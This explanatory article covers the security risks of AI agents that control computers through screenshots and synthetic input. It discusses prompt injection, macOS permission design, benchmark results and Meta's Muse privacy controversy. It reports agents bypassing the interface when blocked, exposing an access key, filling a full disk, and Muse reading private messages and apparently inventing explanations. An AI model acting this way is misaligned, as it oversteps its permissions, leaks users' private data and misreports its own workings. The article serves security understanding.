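# Security risks of AI agents that control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard

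## What is a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The user types a request, such as turning a folder of clothing photos into listings on a resale site, and the agent opens the apps, fills in the forms and presses the buttons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all offer such agents for people's own computers. Google was the last of the four to do so, in November 2026.

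The design that makes these agents useful also makes them a security risk. An agent can press any button its user can, so it can send the user's mail, delete their files and spend their money. It also decides each step from what is on the screen, and strangers often wrote much of that content, so they can influence what the agent does.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions, which produces a chatbot. Many current models also accept pictures, including screenshots. A model by itself can only produce output, so it can draft an email but cannot send it.

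A developer builds an agent by putting an ordinary program, called a harness, around a model. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of actions it may request. It carries out each action the model requests and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. An agent is therefore a model whose output has effects in the world and that works through many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses office email to compare an agent with a chatbot. The chatbot helps word a reply, whereas the agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out an answer and send it.

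The model chooses an action and the harness carries it out, though people usually say that Claude or Gemini "clicked the button". Google's developer guide *Computer use* makes this split explicit. Gemini returns an action, and the developer has to write the code that receives and executes it. Someone can use that code to inspect or refuse an action before it runs.

### Requests and clicks

Software can operate other software in two ways. The older way is through an application programming interface (API), a set of structured requests that a program accepts from other programs. For example, to add a meeting to a calendar through an API, an agent sends a request with named fields for the title, start time and guests. The calendar service checks the agent's credentials, rejects the request if a field is missing, and sends back a structured answer. The service's developers decided in advance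 which requests exist, and they can let a caller read events without letting it delete them.

To create a calendar event through the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and menus meant for people), the agent gets a picture of the calendar window, finds the button for a new event, clicks it, types the title, and gets another picture to check whether it worked. The purpose of a click can't be determined from the click alone. The calendar gives agents the same buttons as people, so an agent that can create an event can also delete one. An API can restrict what a particular caller may do, but an agent using the graphical interface has, by default, the same permissions as the person logged in.

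The main reason to have an agent click instead of calling an API is that clicking works with more software. A great deal of software has no API, or has one that omits the function somebody needs, but nearly all of it can be used through a screen. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented the ability as a change of approach, in which the company would stop building a special tool for each task and teach the model general computer skills that would work on programs designed for people. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) made the same case three months later, calling screen, mouse and keyboard a universal interface and pointing to the "long tail" of uses that specialised interfaces leave out.

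The less common uses are fairly mundane. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer* lists form filling, dashboards and legacy apps with no API among the jobs that developers can now automate. Software testing is another use, since some bugs appear only in the graphical interface and finding them requires clicking through it. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, recommends screen control for such bugs, for settings that a user can change only by clicking, and for information that no plugin can fetch.

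Even so, developers usually avoid screen control when they have a better option. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes screen control as the "broadest and slowest" of the agent's options. Claude Code first looks for an MCP server, which connects models to an outside service through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. If the task is a shell command, meaning a typed instruction to the operating system, it uses the shell. For browser work, it uses a browser extension if the user has set one up. It uses the screen only when none of these fits, which leaves native apps, device simulators and tools without an API.

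Anthropic bases this order on precision and speed, not safety. A one-line shell command can do more damage than many clicks. However, the same page does note a security difference between the two methods. Claude Code's shell tool can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, while screen control runs on the user's actual desktop.

### Two years of products

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024, with no consumer app. As Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the developer supplied the computer and sent the model screenshots of it. Anthropic called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", said the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of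 tasks on a full operating system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. Claude's score rose to 22.0% when it was allowed more steps.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which it offered to American subscribers on its Pro plan. Operator worked in a remote browser that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user could take over that browser at any moment. OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user to take over when a site required a password or payment details, and to decline some tasks, such as bank transactions. The model behind it scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people. In July 2025 OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

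Those early scores are no guide to the agents of late 2026. They matter for security because an agent that fails at most of what its user asks will also fail at much of what an attacker wants, so some of the first products' safety probably came from how often they failed.

In 2026 the agents moved onto the user's own desktop. Anthropic was first, releasing a research preview on 23 March in its apps Claude Cowork and Claude Code for Claude Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) says that working through the screen is slower than a direct integration and that complex tasks sometimes need a second try. It advises users to start with apps they trust and to avoid using the feature with sensitive data. The feature reached Windows on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). It also worked with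 Dispatch, Anthropic's tool for assigning tasks from a phone, so the agent could operate a desktop while its owner was away from it.

On 16 April, OpenAI gave Codex what it called background computer use on the Mac (*Codex for (almost) everything*, 2026). The agent has its own cursor, and several agents can work in parallel on one machine while the user keeps using other apps.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States, on 8 September. At launch it ran on Meta's servers, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as secure and private. Muse came to the Mac within two weeks. There it could work with a person's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail inside their native apps, according to a TechCrunch report of 18 September quoted in Tsai's *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (2026).

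In July, Google's agent Gemini Spark became able to act on files on a Mac, but only in folders that the user had linked (MacRumors, *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation*, 2026). Screen control followed on 19 November, when Friedman (2026) announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* that Gemini's Mac app could now navigate apps and websites. Bloomberg's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026) describes the launch as matching a feature that rival assistants already had. It gives two of Google's examples: colour-grading a batch of photographs in the user's preferred design software, and preparing the clothing listings mentioned above. The feature is open to paying subscribers in the United States. The user can start it with a typed command, and Gemini then works in a background window through tasks of dozens of actions,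 as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*. Users can watch or pause the work, approve key actions, and choose which apps Gemini may enter.

Background windows and tasks sent from a phone weaken one of the early safeguards, which was having the user watch the agent. The announcements mostly don't mention this. OpenAI required Operator's users to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The selling point of a background agent is that users don't have to watch it, although they still can through a preview pane.

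### Where the agent runs

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

The companies have known about prompt injection from early on. OpenAI listed it alongside phishing among the risks of Operator on the day Operator launched. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* also covers indirect injection, in which an attacker shares malicious content with a user who then unintentionally includes it in a prompt. The damage a successful injection can do depends heavily on what the agent can access, and therefore on where it runs.

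Some agents, such as Google's auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, work only inside the user's own browser. They have no general access to the computer's other apps, but they may have access to the browser's logged-in sessions, which for many people include mail, shopping and work accounts. The open web is also where an agent is most likely to encounter text written by people the user doesn't know. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google calls the agent experimental and tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task.

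Other agents work on a remote virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on the company's servers. Operator worked this way, though it used only a browser. So does Muse in its original form, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes as having a "dedicated secure computer with its own browser". This arrangement keeps the agent away from the files on the user's laptop and lets it keep working when the laptop is off. It protects the user's accounts much less. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. An attacker who hijacked such an agent would not find the user's personal files on the virtual machine, but might still do harm if the agent could send mail in the user's name.

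The third place is the user's own desktop, where the 2026 products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work, as Muse now does. On a Mac, the user must first grant the agent permission to see the screen and control other apps. The agent may then be able to reach local files, native mail and messaging apps, and anything else on the screen. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that "the trust boundary is different" from that of the sandboxed shell.

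A shared screen can leak private information to an agent. Tsai's post includes a report from The Verge that Muse asked Jason Aten, a contributing editor at *Inc.*, about a conversation in Apple's Messages app. Aten said he had never given Muse access to his messages. Muse replied that it had seen the notification previews, not the message history. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, so this answer may be wrong. If it is right, the agent got private text from an app that Aten thought was closed to it, with no attacker involved.

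A desktop agent also combines dangers that the other two arrangements keep partly separate. According to Deutscher, Gemini on the Mac can move data between web pages and local programs in either direction. The same agent can therefore read a page that a stranger wrote and handle files that were never meant to leave the machine, all during one task.

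## How does a model turn a picture of a screen into clicks and keystrokes?

### One cycle of the loop

In the earlier example of an agent adding a meeting to the user's calendar, the harness first requests a screenshot from the operating system. It then shrinks the screenshot, because models accept images only up to a certain size. According to Anthropic, Claude Code captures 3456×2234 pixels on a 16-inch MacBook Pro and reduces them to roughly 1372×887, which is about a sixth as many pixels.

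The harness sends the smaller picture to the model, along with the user's instructions, a list of available actions and a history of the task so far. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send the history every time. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key combination, waiting and taking a new screenshot.

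The model replies with an action and its details, such as a left click at (600, 300), the position of the calendar's button for a new event. The coordinates are in pixels, measured right and down from the top left corner of the shrunken picture. The harness finds the matching point on the real display and produces synthetic input there, meaning mouse or keyboard events generated by software rather than a person. The calendar opens a blank event, as it would for a person. The model then receives a new screenshot showing the result and requests its next action. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

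A request to type contains only the text. The operating system delivers the keystrokes to whichever field has the keyboard focus, usually the one clicked last. If the click on the title field missed, the meeting's title goes somewhere else, possibly into a chat message to a colleague. The next screenshot should show the mistake, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

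The model can also request several actions in one reply, which Anthropic calls a batch. For example, it might click a search box, type a query and ask for a screenshot. The harness carries out the actions in order and stops if one fails. Batches save time but make supervision harder, because a whole sequence can finish before the model or the user sees any of its effects. Anthropic therefore tells developers who require a person's confirmation for important actions to request it before each action in the batch.

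Screenshots also make the history long. Each one takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the small pieces in which a model processes its input), so a hundred of them take at least 100,000. A harness can drop old screenshots, and Anthropic suggests keeping only the last three for its older models. Anthropic advises against dropping them for its newest models, where removing a screenshot invalidates the reasoning that followed it. A screenshot that stays in the history, including any hostile text in it, can keep affecting the model's choices.

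### Pixels and the accessibility tree

A harness can also read the screen without taking a picture. Operating systems have an accessibility interface, which lets assistive software, such as screen readers for blind people, read and operate other apps. It provides an accessibility tree, a structured list of each app's windows, buttons and text. The calendar's button might appear there as an element of type "button" with the label "New Event", a position and a size. The harness can pass this list to the model as text, and the model can pick an element from it. The harness can often press that element through the accessibility interface, without using coordinates.

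The tree gives exact wording where a shrunken picture may be illegible. It can also show that a button is disabled, or include table rows that the user would have to scroll to see. However, its quality depends on the app's developers. If they didn't label an icon, the tree may contain only a nameless button. A game, a drawing canvas or a window showing a remote computer can appear as one empty rectangle, because the app draws the contents itself without describing them. Colours and the contents of photographs are usually missing too. The tree may also contain text that no person can see on the screen, and that text could carry a prompt injection.

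Screenshots work with any app that draws to the screen, and they show the model roughly what a person would see. They leave out whatever is covered by another window or scrolled out of view. They can also omit things that are visible on the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of dropdown menus drawn by the operating system, which don't appear in a capture of the browser's page area. The menu the model needs is then missing from its screenshot, so the model appears to be failing at the task.

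Web pages have a similar structure, called the document object model, and Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. On the desktop, models can now do well with screenshots alone. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a standard test of desktop tasks, without the accessibility tree or the option of writing code.

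### Learning to find a button

A model that accepts pictures typically cuts each one into small squares and turns every square into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the words of the request. It then produces coordinates piece by piece, like the rest of its output. This design does not guarantee that the coordinates will be right, and a model may describe a window well but be unable to locate anything in it. Willison noted in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the position of a point in a screenshot, but the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could.

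Developers can teach a model where to click with examples that pair a screenshot and a description, such as "the button that saves the file", with the correct position. A program can collect many such pairs from web pages without anyone marking the pictures by hand, because the browser already stores the position of each link and button. Developers can then let the model practise whole tasks on virtual machines and use reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes successful behaviour more likely. This practice can teach skills that examples of single clicks can't, such as closing a dialog that is in the way or trying a menu when a button does nothing.

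Models have become much better at finding where to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element on a screen, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%, Claude Fable 5 87.3% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Small targets are still harder to click than large ones, and shrinking the screenshot makes them smaller. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 image. To compensate, the model can use the zoom action to request part of the screen at full resolution before it clicks, or it can use the keyboard for very small controls. Anthropic also tried cutting the screenshot into tiles and overlaying a coordinate grid, but found no consistent benefit from either.

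### From the image to the display

Even when the model has found the right button, the harness can click in the wrong place because it has to convert between three coordinate grids, two of which are easy to confuse on modern displays.

Take a laptop display with 2880×1800 pixels. macOS doesn't position windows by these pixels. It uses a coarser grid of layout points, here 1440×900, in which each point covers a square of 2×2 pixels. (This is how a sharper display can show text at the same size as an older one.) The third grid is the screenshot, which the harness has shrunk to 1200×750. The model has requested a click at (600, 300) in that image, and macOS expects mouse positions in points, so the harness multiplies each number by the ratio of the display's size in points to the size of the image:

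x = 600 × 1440/1200 = 720

y = 300 × 900/750 = 360

The click belongs at (720, 360), which is halfway across the display and 40% of the way down, the same position the button had in the image.

Now suppose the developer uses the display's size in pixels by mistake. The ratio becomes 2880/1200, or 2.4, and the result is (1440, 720). macOS reads these numbers as points, so on a display 1440 points wide, the click goes to the right edge, 80% of the way down instead of 40%.

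Anthropic's sample code for developers includes a check that would catch this click. It rejects positions outside the display, and horizontal positions on this display run from 0 to 1439. But the same mistake with a button at (500, 250) in the image gives (1200, 600) instead of (600, 300). That point is inside the display, so the check allows the click, which activates whatever is there.

A related fault was common. Anthropic's system used to shrink oversized images without telling the developer. The model then gave positions in the smaller image, but the harness treated them as positions in the original. In May 2026 Anthropic called this kind of mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The current version of its tool rejects oversized images with an error.

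### When the screen changes before the click

An agent works from still pictures, and the screen can change while the model chooses an action. A notification can appear, a page can finish loading and push its buttons down, or another app can open a dialog. The harness still clicks at the chosen position. A person can correct their aim if a button moves, but an agent that relies on single screenshots gets no new information until the next one.

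*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a travel booking task designed around the delay between screenshot and click. A promotional pop-up drifts across the page while the agent tries to close it. The model can reason correctly about the close button, which is clearly visible in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

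Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is safe, then acts on that result after the thing has changed. A pop-up usually causes only a wasted click, but the harm could be much greater if a dialog asking whether to delete a folder opened where the agent was about to press "OK" in another window.

Batching makes the problem worse because the model chooses several actions from a single screenshot. The harness stops a batch at the first failure, but this is only partial protection. A click on the wrong button still registers as successful, so the rest of the batch runs.

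A developer can narrow the gap by having the harness take a second picture just before clicking and cancel the action if the area around the target has changed. The harness can also press the element through the accessibility interface, where a request to press a button that no longer exists should fail instead of pressing whatever replaced it. Neither method helps when the screen looks the same but the facts behind the task have changed. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, a chat message changes the rules for a purchase order while the agent is reading a different request. The agent has to notice the message and revise what it has already done, but the agents tested often carried on with the old rules.

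### How well agents now do these tasks

The usual measure of desktop skill is OSWorld, a benchmark on which the first agents of 2024 and 2025 did poorly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as a set of 369 tasks in real computer environments, spanning Ubuntu (a version of Linux), Windows and macOS. An agent has to do things like edit a spreadsheet or change a setting, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The median task takes a person about two minutes. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a version that fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks, according to the model-tracking site gentic.news.

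In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% and became the first model to pass the human score of 72.4%, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*. By August, the best system on Yutori's copy of the official table had reached 90.2%. The margin over people is approximate because the human score is older than the repair. Still, agents have clearly gone from failing most of these short tasks to completing most of them, so any safety that came from their frequent failures is gone.

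OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks resemble office work and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old web portal, using receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank account and staff details from an earlier report. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can earn a partial score without finishing. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%.

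Scores rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, which supplies browsers for agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% of tasks completed in full. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's latest models followed in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among their improvements.

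The gap between partial and full scores suggests what remains difficult. Agents complete most of a long job but leave something wrong. The detailed analysis in OSWorld 2.0 covers models from June, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so its exact rates are out of date. Those two models completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted results without checking them. Basic clicking was rarely the cause. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

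The agents also struggled with some tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Many of the hard ones involved quick changes on the screen or visually checking the result.

The newest models still make errors of perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% under a stricter test, which grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and gave a model credit for a set only if it answered every variant correctly four times in a row.

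Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers), followed by miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the errors. Extra reasoning helped little with such questions. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer, also reports consistent weaknesses.

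Neither set of questions measures how well an agent operates a desktop, and the models tested on the first set had no tools, so they could not zoom in. The findings are relevant because a long task requires an agent to perceive the screen correctly many times. If an agent hit the right target 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 37% chance of making a hundred clicks without a miss. In practice, an agent can notice a miss in the next screenshot and try again. Retrying works if a menu failed to open, but it doesn't undo a message sent to the wrong person.

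Agents can also cause damage when no attacker is involved and every click lands where they intended. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as asked and exposed an access key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent noticed that the disk was nearly full and filled it anyway with audio files for its task. Agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that the researchers examined, often when something blocked them.

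Newer models misbehave less often. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. It ran them all in the same simple harness, without its usual extra protections. The rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

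## What may an app do once it is allowed to control the computer?

The damage a misbehaving agent can do depends largely on what the operating system lets it access. A newly installed Mac app can't click in other apps or capture their windows until the user agrees. The permission to click in other apps is one of the broadest Apple offers, and Apple began to narrow it in autumn 2026, citing the risks of AI agents.

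### How a Mac records consent

On older desktop systems, a program had the same rights as the person who started it. Every game and utility a person ran could open that person's saved letters. The operating system kept other users out of those files but did little to keep out the owner's own software.

macOS adds a check on the app itself. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, an app has needed the user's consent to open files in protected places such as the Documents folder, a rule set out in Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The system that keeps track of this consent is TCC, short for Transparency, Consent, and Control. It treats the camera, the microphone, contacts, photographs and many other things as separate rights, so a user can let a video-call app use the camera and refuse it the contacts.

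When an app tries to use something protected, TCC checks for an earlier decision on whether to allow it. If it finds none, macOS shows a prompt or, for the most powerful permissions, sends the user to System Settings to turn on a switch. TCC stores the answer in a database and applies it from then on. It identifies the app by its developer's digital signature, so another program can't get the permission by taking the same name.

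Anyone who could edit that database could grant themselves any permission it stored. Before macOS 27 (also called Golden Gate), an attacker with Full Disk Access could alter the user's privacy settings this way. Apple has since moved the file to a protected location, according to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post on Michael Tsai's blog. The post also describes an undocumented change. macOS has long guarded the data folders of sandboxed apps, and version 27 extends that protection to other apps, but only those Apple selected. One user noticed the change only because Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, could no longer open Firefox's profile folder.

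Two features of TCC matter particularly for agents. First, it normally counts a command-line program as part of the terminal app that started it. If a user lets Terminal access the whole disk because one tool needs it, every other tool they run there, including a coding agent, gets the same access.

The second is that TCC records which app may do something but not why. Suppose a user lets an agent read the Documents folder. macOS will then let the agent open a file there whether the user asked for it or a web page contained instructions to open it, because both requests come from the same approved app.

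### Four permissions and one text message

The four Mac permissions that matter most here are Full Disk Access, Screen Recording, Automation and Accessibility. Their differences are easiest to see with a single piece of private data, such as a friend's message in Apple's Messages app.

Full Disk Access gives an app access to files that macOS normally closes to it, including system files, mail, browsing history and the database on the disk where Messages stores conversations. An app with this permission can read years of conversations at once without opening Messages or showing anything on the screen. The permission alone doesn't let it click or type in other apps.

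The Screen Recording permission lets an app capture the windows of other apps. An app with only this permission could read a friend's message while the conversation was open, but it couldn't scroll up to see earlier ones. It could also capture anything else on the screen, such as a notification or a bank statement in another window.

Automation lets one app send structured commands to another, much like the API requests described earlier. macOS asks the user to approve each pair of apps separately, so permission to control Mail doesn't include permission to control Messages. The receiving app's developers decide which commands it accepts. Mail has commands for reading and sending messages, while many apps have few commands or none.

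The Accessibility permission lets an app read the accessibility tree of other apps and operate them with synthetic input. For example, it could open Messages, scroll through and read a conversation, and send a reply in the user's name. In macOS 27, Apple renamed the permission "Device Control and Data Access", which describes it more accurately. According to Apple's explanation in version 27.2, reproduced in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), apps with this permission can read and send email, edit contacts and photos, and "monitor your keyboard, track websites, record your screen, control any app".

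A computer-use agent needs the Accessibility permission to click and type, and Screen Recording to take screenshots. It doesn't need Automation or Full Disk Access for these tasks. Developers may still ask for them because many agents also work with local files, and reading a file directly is faster and more reliable than opening it in an app and scrolling.

An app with both Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions has less need for narrower ones, because it can operate other apps and read what they display. If a user refuses an agent access to their contacts, for example, the agent can still open Apple's Contacts app and read them on the screen. TCC's separate switches for contacts, photographs and calendars therefore give little protection against such an app.

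Full Disk Access lets an agent read more data, faster. An agent limited to the screen has to page through a mailbox, which is slow, and the user might notice. An agent that can open the files can read the whole mailbox at once. With both screen control and Full Disk Access, an agent can read nearly everything the user has stored and act in nearly any app where the user is logged in. Some actions still require a password or a fingerprint, but sending an email usually doesn't.

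An app that can read private data can usually send it elsewhere, because macOS doesn't normally ask the user before an app connects to the internet. Agents do this routinely. The models behind the main products run on the companies' servers, so the harness uploads each screenshot, including any private data visible in it.

### Why a permission for screen readers is so broad

Apple created the accessibility interface for people who can't see the screen or can't use a mouse and keyboard. A screen reader has to read aloud whatever its user moves to, in any app. Voice control software has to be able to press any button, including those in newly installed apps and in system settings and dialogs. If the permission covered only a list of named apps, a blind user would be unable to use any new app until somebody changed the list, and changing it might require a screen reader. Assistive software often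 has its own keyboard commands, so it also needs to receive keystrokes while another app is in front.

Developers of other software use the interface for different purposes. A window manager uses it to arrange other apps' windows, and a text expander uses it to detect an abbreviation and type out the full phrase. Some programs need very little of it. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer of workplace monitoring software writes that their program uses the interface only to read the front window's title. The program still needs the same permission as software that can operate every app on the Mac.

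Agents are closer to the permission's original purpose than window managers are because, like voice control software, they may need to press any button in any app. But a person using voice control chooses what to press, while an agent's model makes that choice itself, partly based on text that a stranger may have written. Apple designed the permission for software that carries out its user's choices, and the old switch did not distinguish such software from agents.

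### Did Muse read a columnist's messages?

These permissions are broad, which probably explains much of the argument over Jason Aten's complaint that Muse knew about a conversation in Messages that he had never let it read.

Meta denied that Muse had read a writer's messages without his consent, but TechRadar's headline, *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, presents the allegation as fact.

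Manton Reece, who develops the blogging service Micro.blog, tested whether the allegation was technically possible. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes test code he added to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. The code tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it because the app lacked Full Disk Access. Reece then had his app try to control Terminal, to see whether an agent could use the access another app already had. macOS asked for permission, and Reece argues that Aten would have noticed such a prompt. He concludes that Muse almost certainly doesn't read the database without permission, and he thinks it made up its explanation that it had seen notification previews.

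The test is good evidence about the database, but an agent doesn't need the database if it can read the window. Reuters demonstrated this in November with Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On a Mac, it did so by combining the accessibility and screenshot tools, using permissions it had received during setup.

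Signal's encryption did not keep the messages from being read, because it protects them while they travel between devices. The app has to decrypt messages to display them, and anything that can read the window can then read them.

Meta had its own system for limiting what Muse could reach. Users connect services to Muse through a tool called Connector. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, that allows Muse's actions on connected services, blocks them or sends them to the user for approval. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it write. In the Reuters test, Muse got the Signal messages without going through Connector, so a user who checked the list of connected services would have had no reason to think that Muse could read Signal.

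Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That statement and Aten's complaint could both be true. He may have turned on device control when he set up Muse, which would have given it explicit permission covering Messages, without realizing that this let Muse read his messages. This is a guess, since nobody has established which permissions Muse had on his Mac at the time or how it learned of the conversation, and Reece notes how hard that would be to reconstruct now.

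The Reuters test also doesn't show how often Muse reads private messages unprompted, because the testers had asked it to read them. Reuters began looking into Signal after seeing an internal post by a Meta employee whose Muse had reminded her, unprompted, to answer a message from her sister. More than two dozen internal posts, including hers, described unwanted behaviour. In others, Muse reported bank balances to people who had never discussed banking with it. Roberts called the cases isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, which the model had made up. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a similar explanation: built-in prompts encourage Muse to start conversations between sessions, and it seemed to respond by inventing messages. Reuters couldn't determine whether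 the bank balances were real.

### Apple's changes from October to December 2026

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that users would be able to grant it only "with very explicit user action". Apple argued that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk, and that more capable and autonomous agents would make this worse. Apple also raised concerns about other people's privacy, as Pogorelec reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026). A user who gives an app access to their messages also exposes what their friends wrote, and the friends get no prompt.

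Apple gave no date for its new controls on Full Disk Access and didn't explain how they would work, which worried developers and users of other software. Apple had described the permission as a way to let backup apps function. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that "nonsense" and listed the apps that had it on his own Mac. Few were backup apps, and the rest included launchers, a news reader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game. He agreed with Apple about the danger from agents but feared that the company might restrict the permission to a few approved kinds of app.

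Apple didn't go that far. It gave developers details of its changes on 16 November, the day MacRumors published *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026), and released the changes for testing in the second beta of macOS 27.3. The main change splits "Device Control and Data Access" into two settings. One is called Accessibility again and is for assistive technology. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for apps that control other apps or automate tasks, including computer-use agents.

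The split lets Apple keep a single allow-or-refuse decision for screen readers, while users can now choose which apps an agent may control. Hackett gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages. Requests for Full Disk Access work similarly. Users can choose specific protected folders for most apps, but they simply allow or refuse access for backup software.

Users can still give an agent full access. Apple's support document, quoted by Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, warns that an app allowed to bypass the protections can see every window, including those in the background, and "capture every keystroke". Viticci expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give Codex or Claude full access anyway. He thinks the narrower options could also attract people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with the whole computer but might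 trust them with one folder. The companies would first have to make their agents work with partial access, which Apple has told developers to prepare for.

Letting users choose which apps the agent may use would have addressed Aten's complaint, because a user could leave Messages off the list. It is less useful for browsers, because a browser counts as one app and a rule about apps can't separate the accounts logged in there. An agent allowed to use Mail can still read mail from strangers and send mail to them.

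Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. This works poorly for agents that run in the background or take tasks from a phone, because someone has to be at the Mac to answer.

The beta also adds indicators to the menu bar. One lists the apps that have Full Disk Access, and another appears when an app controls a different app through the override. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites several early testers on Reddit who complained that they couldn't dismiss the second indicator. One found it "super annoying", especially for window managers, which the tester had already approved.

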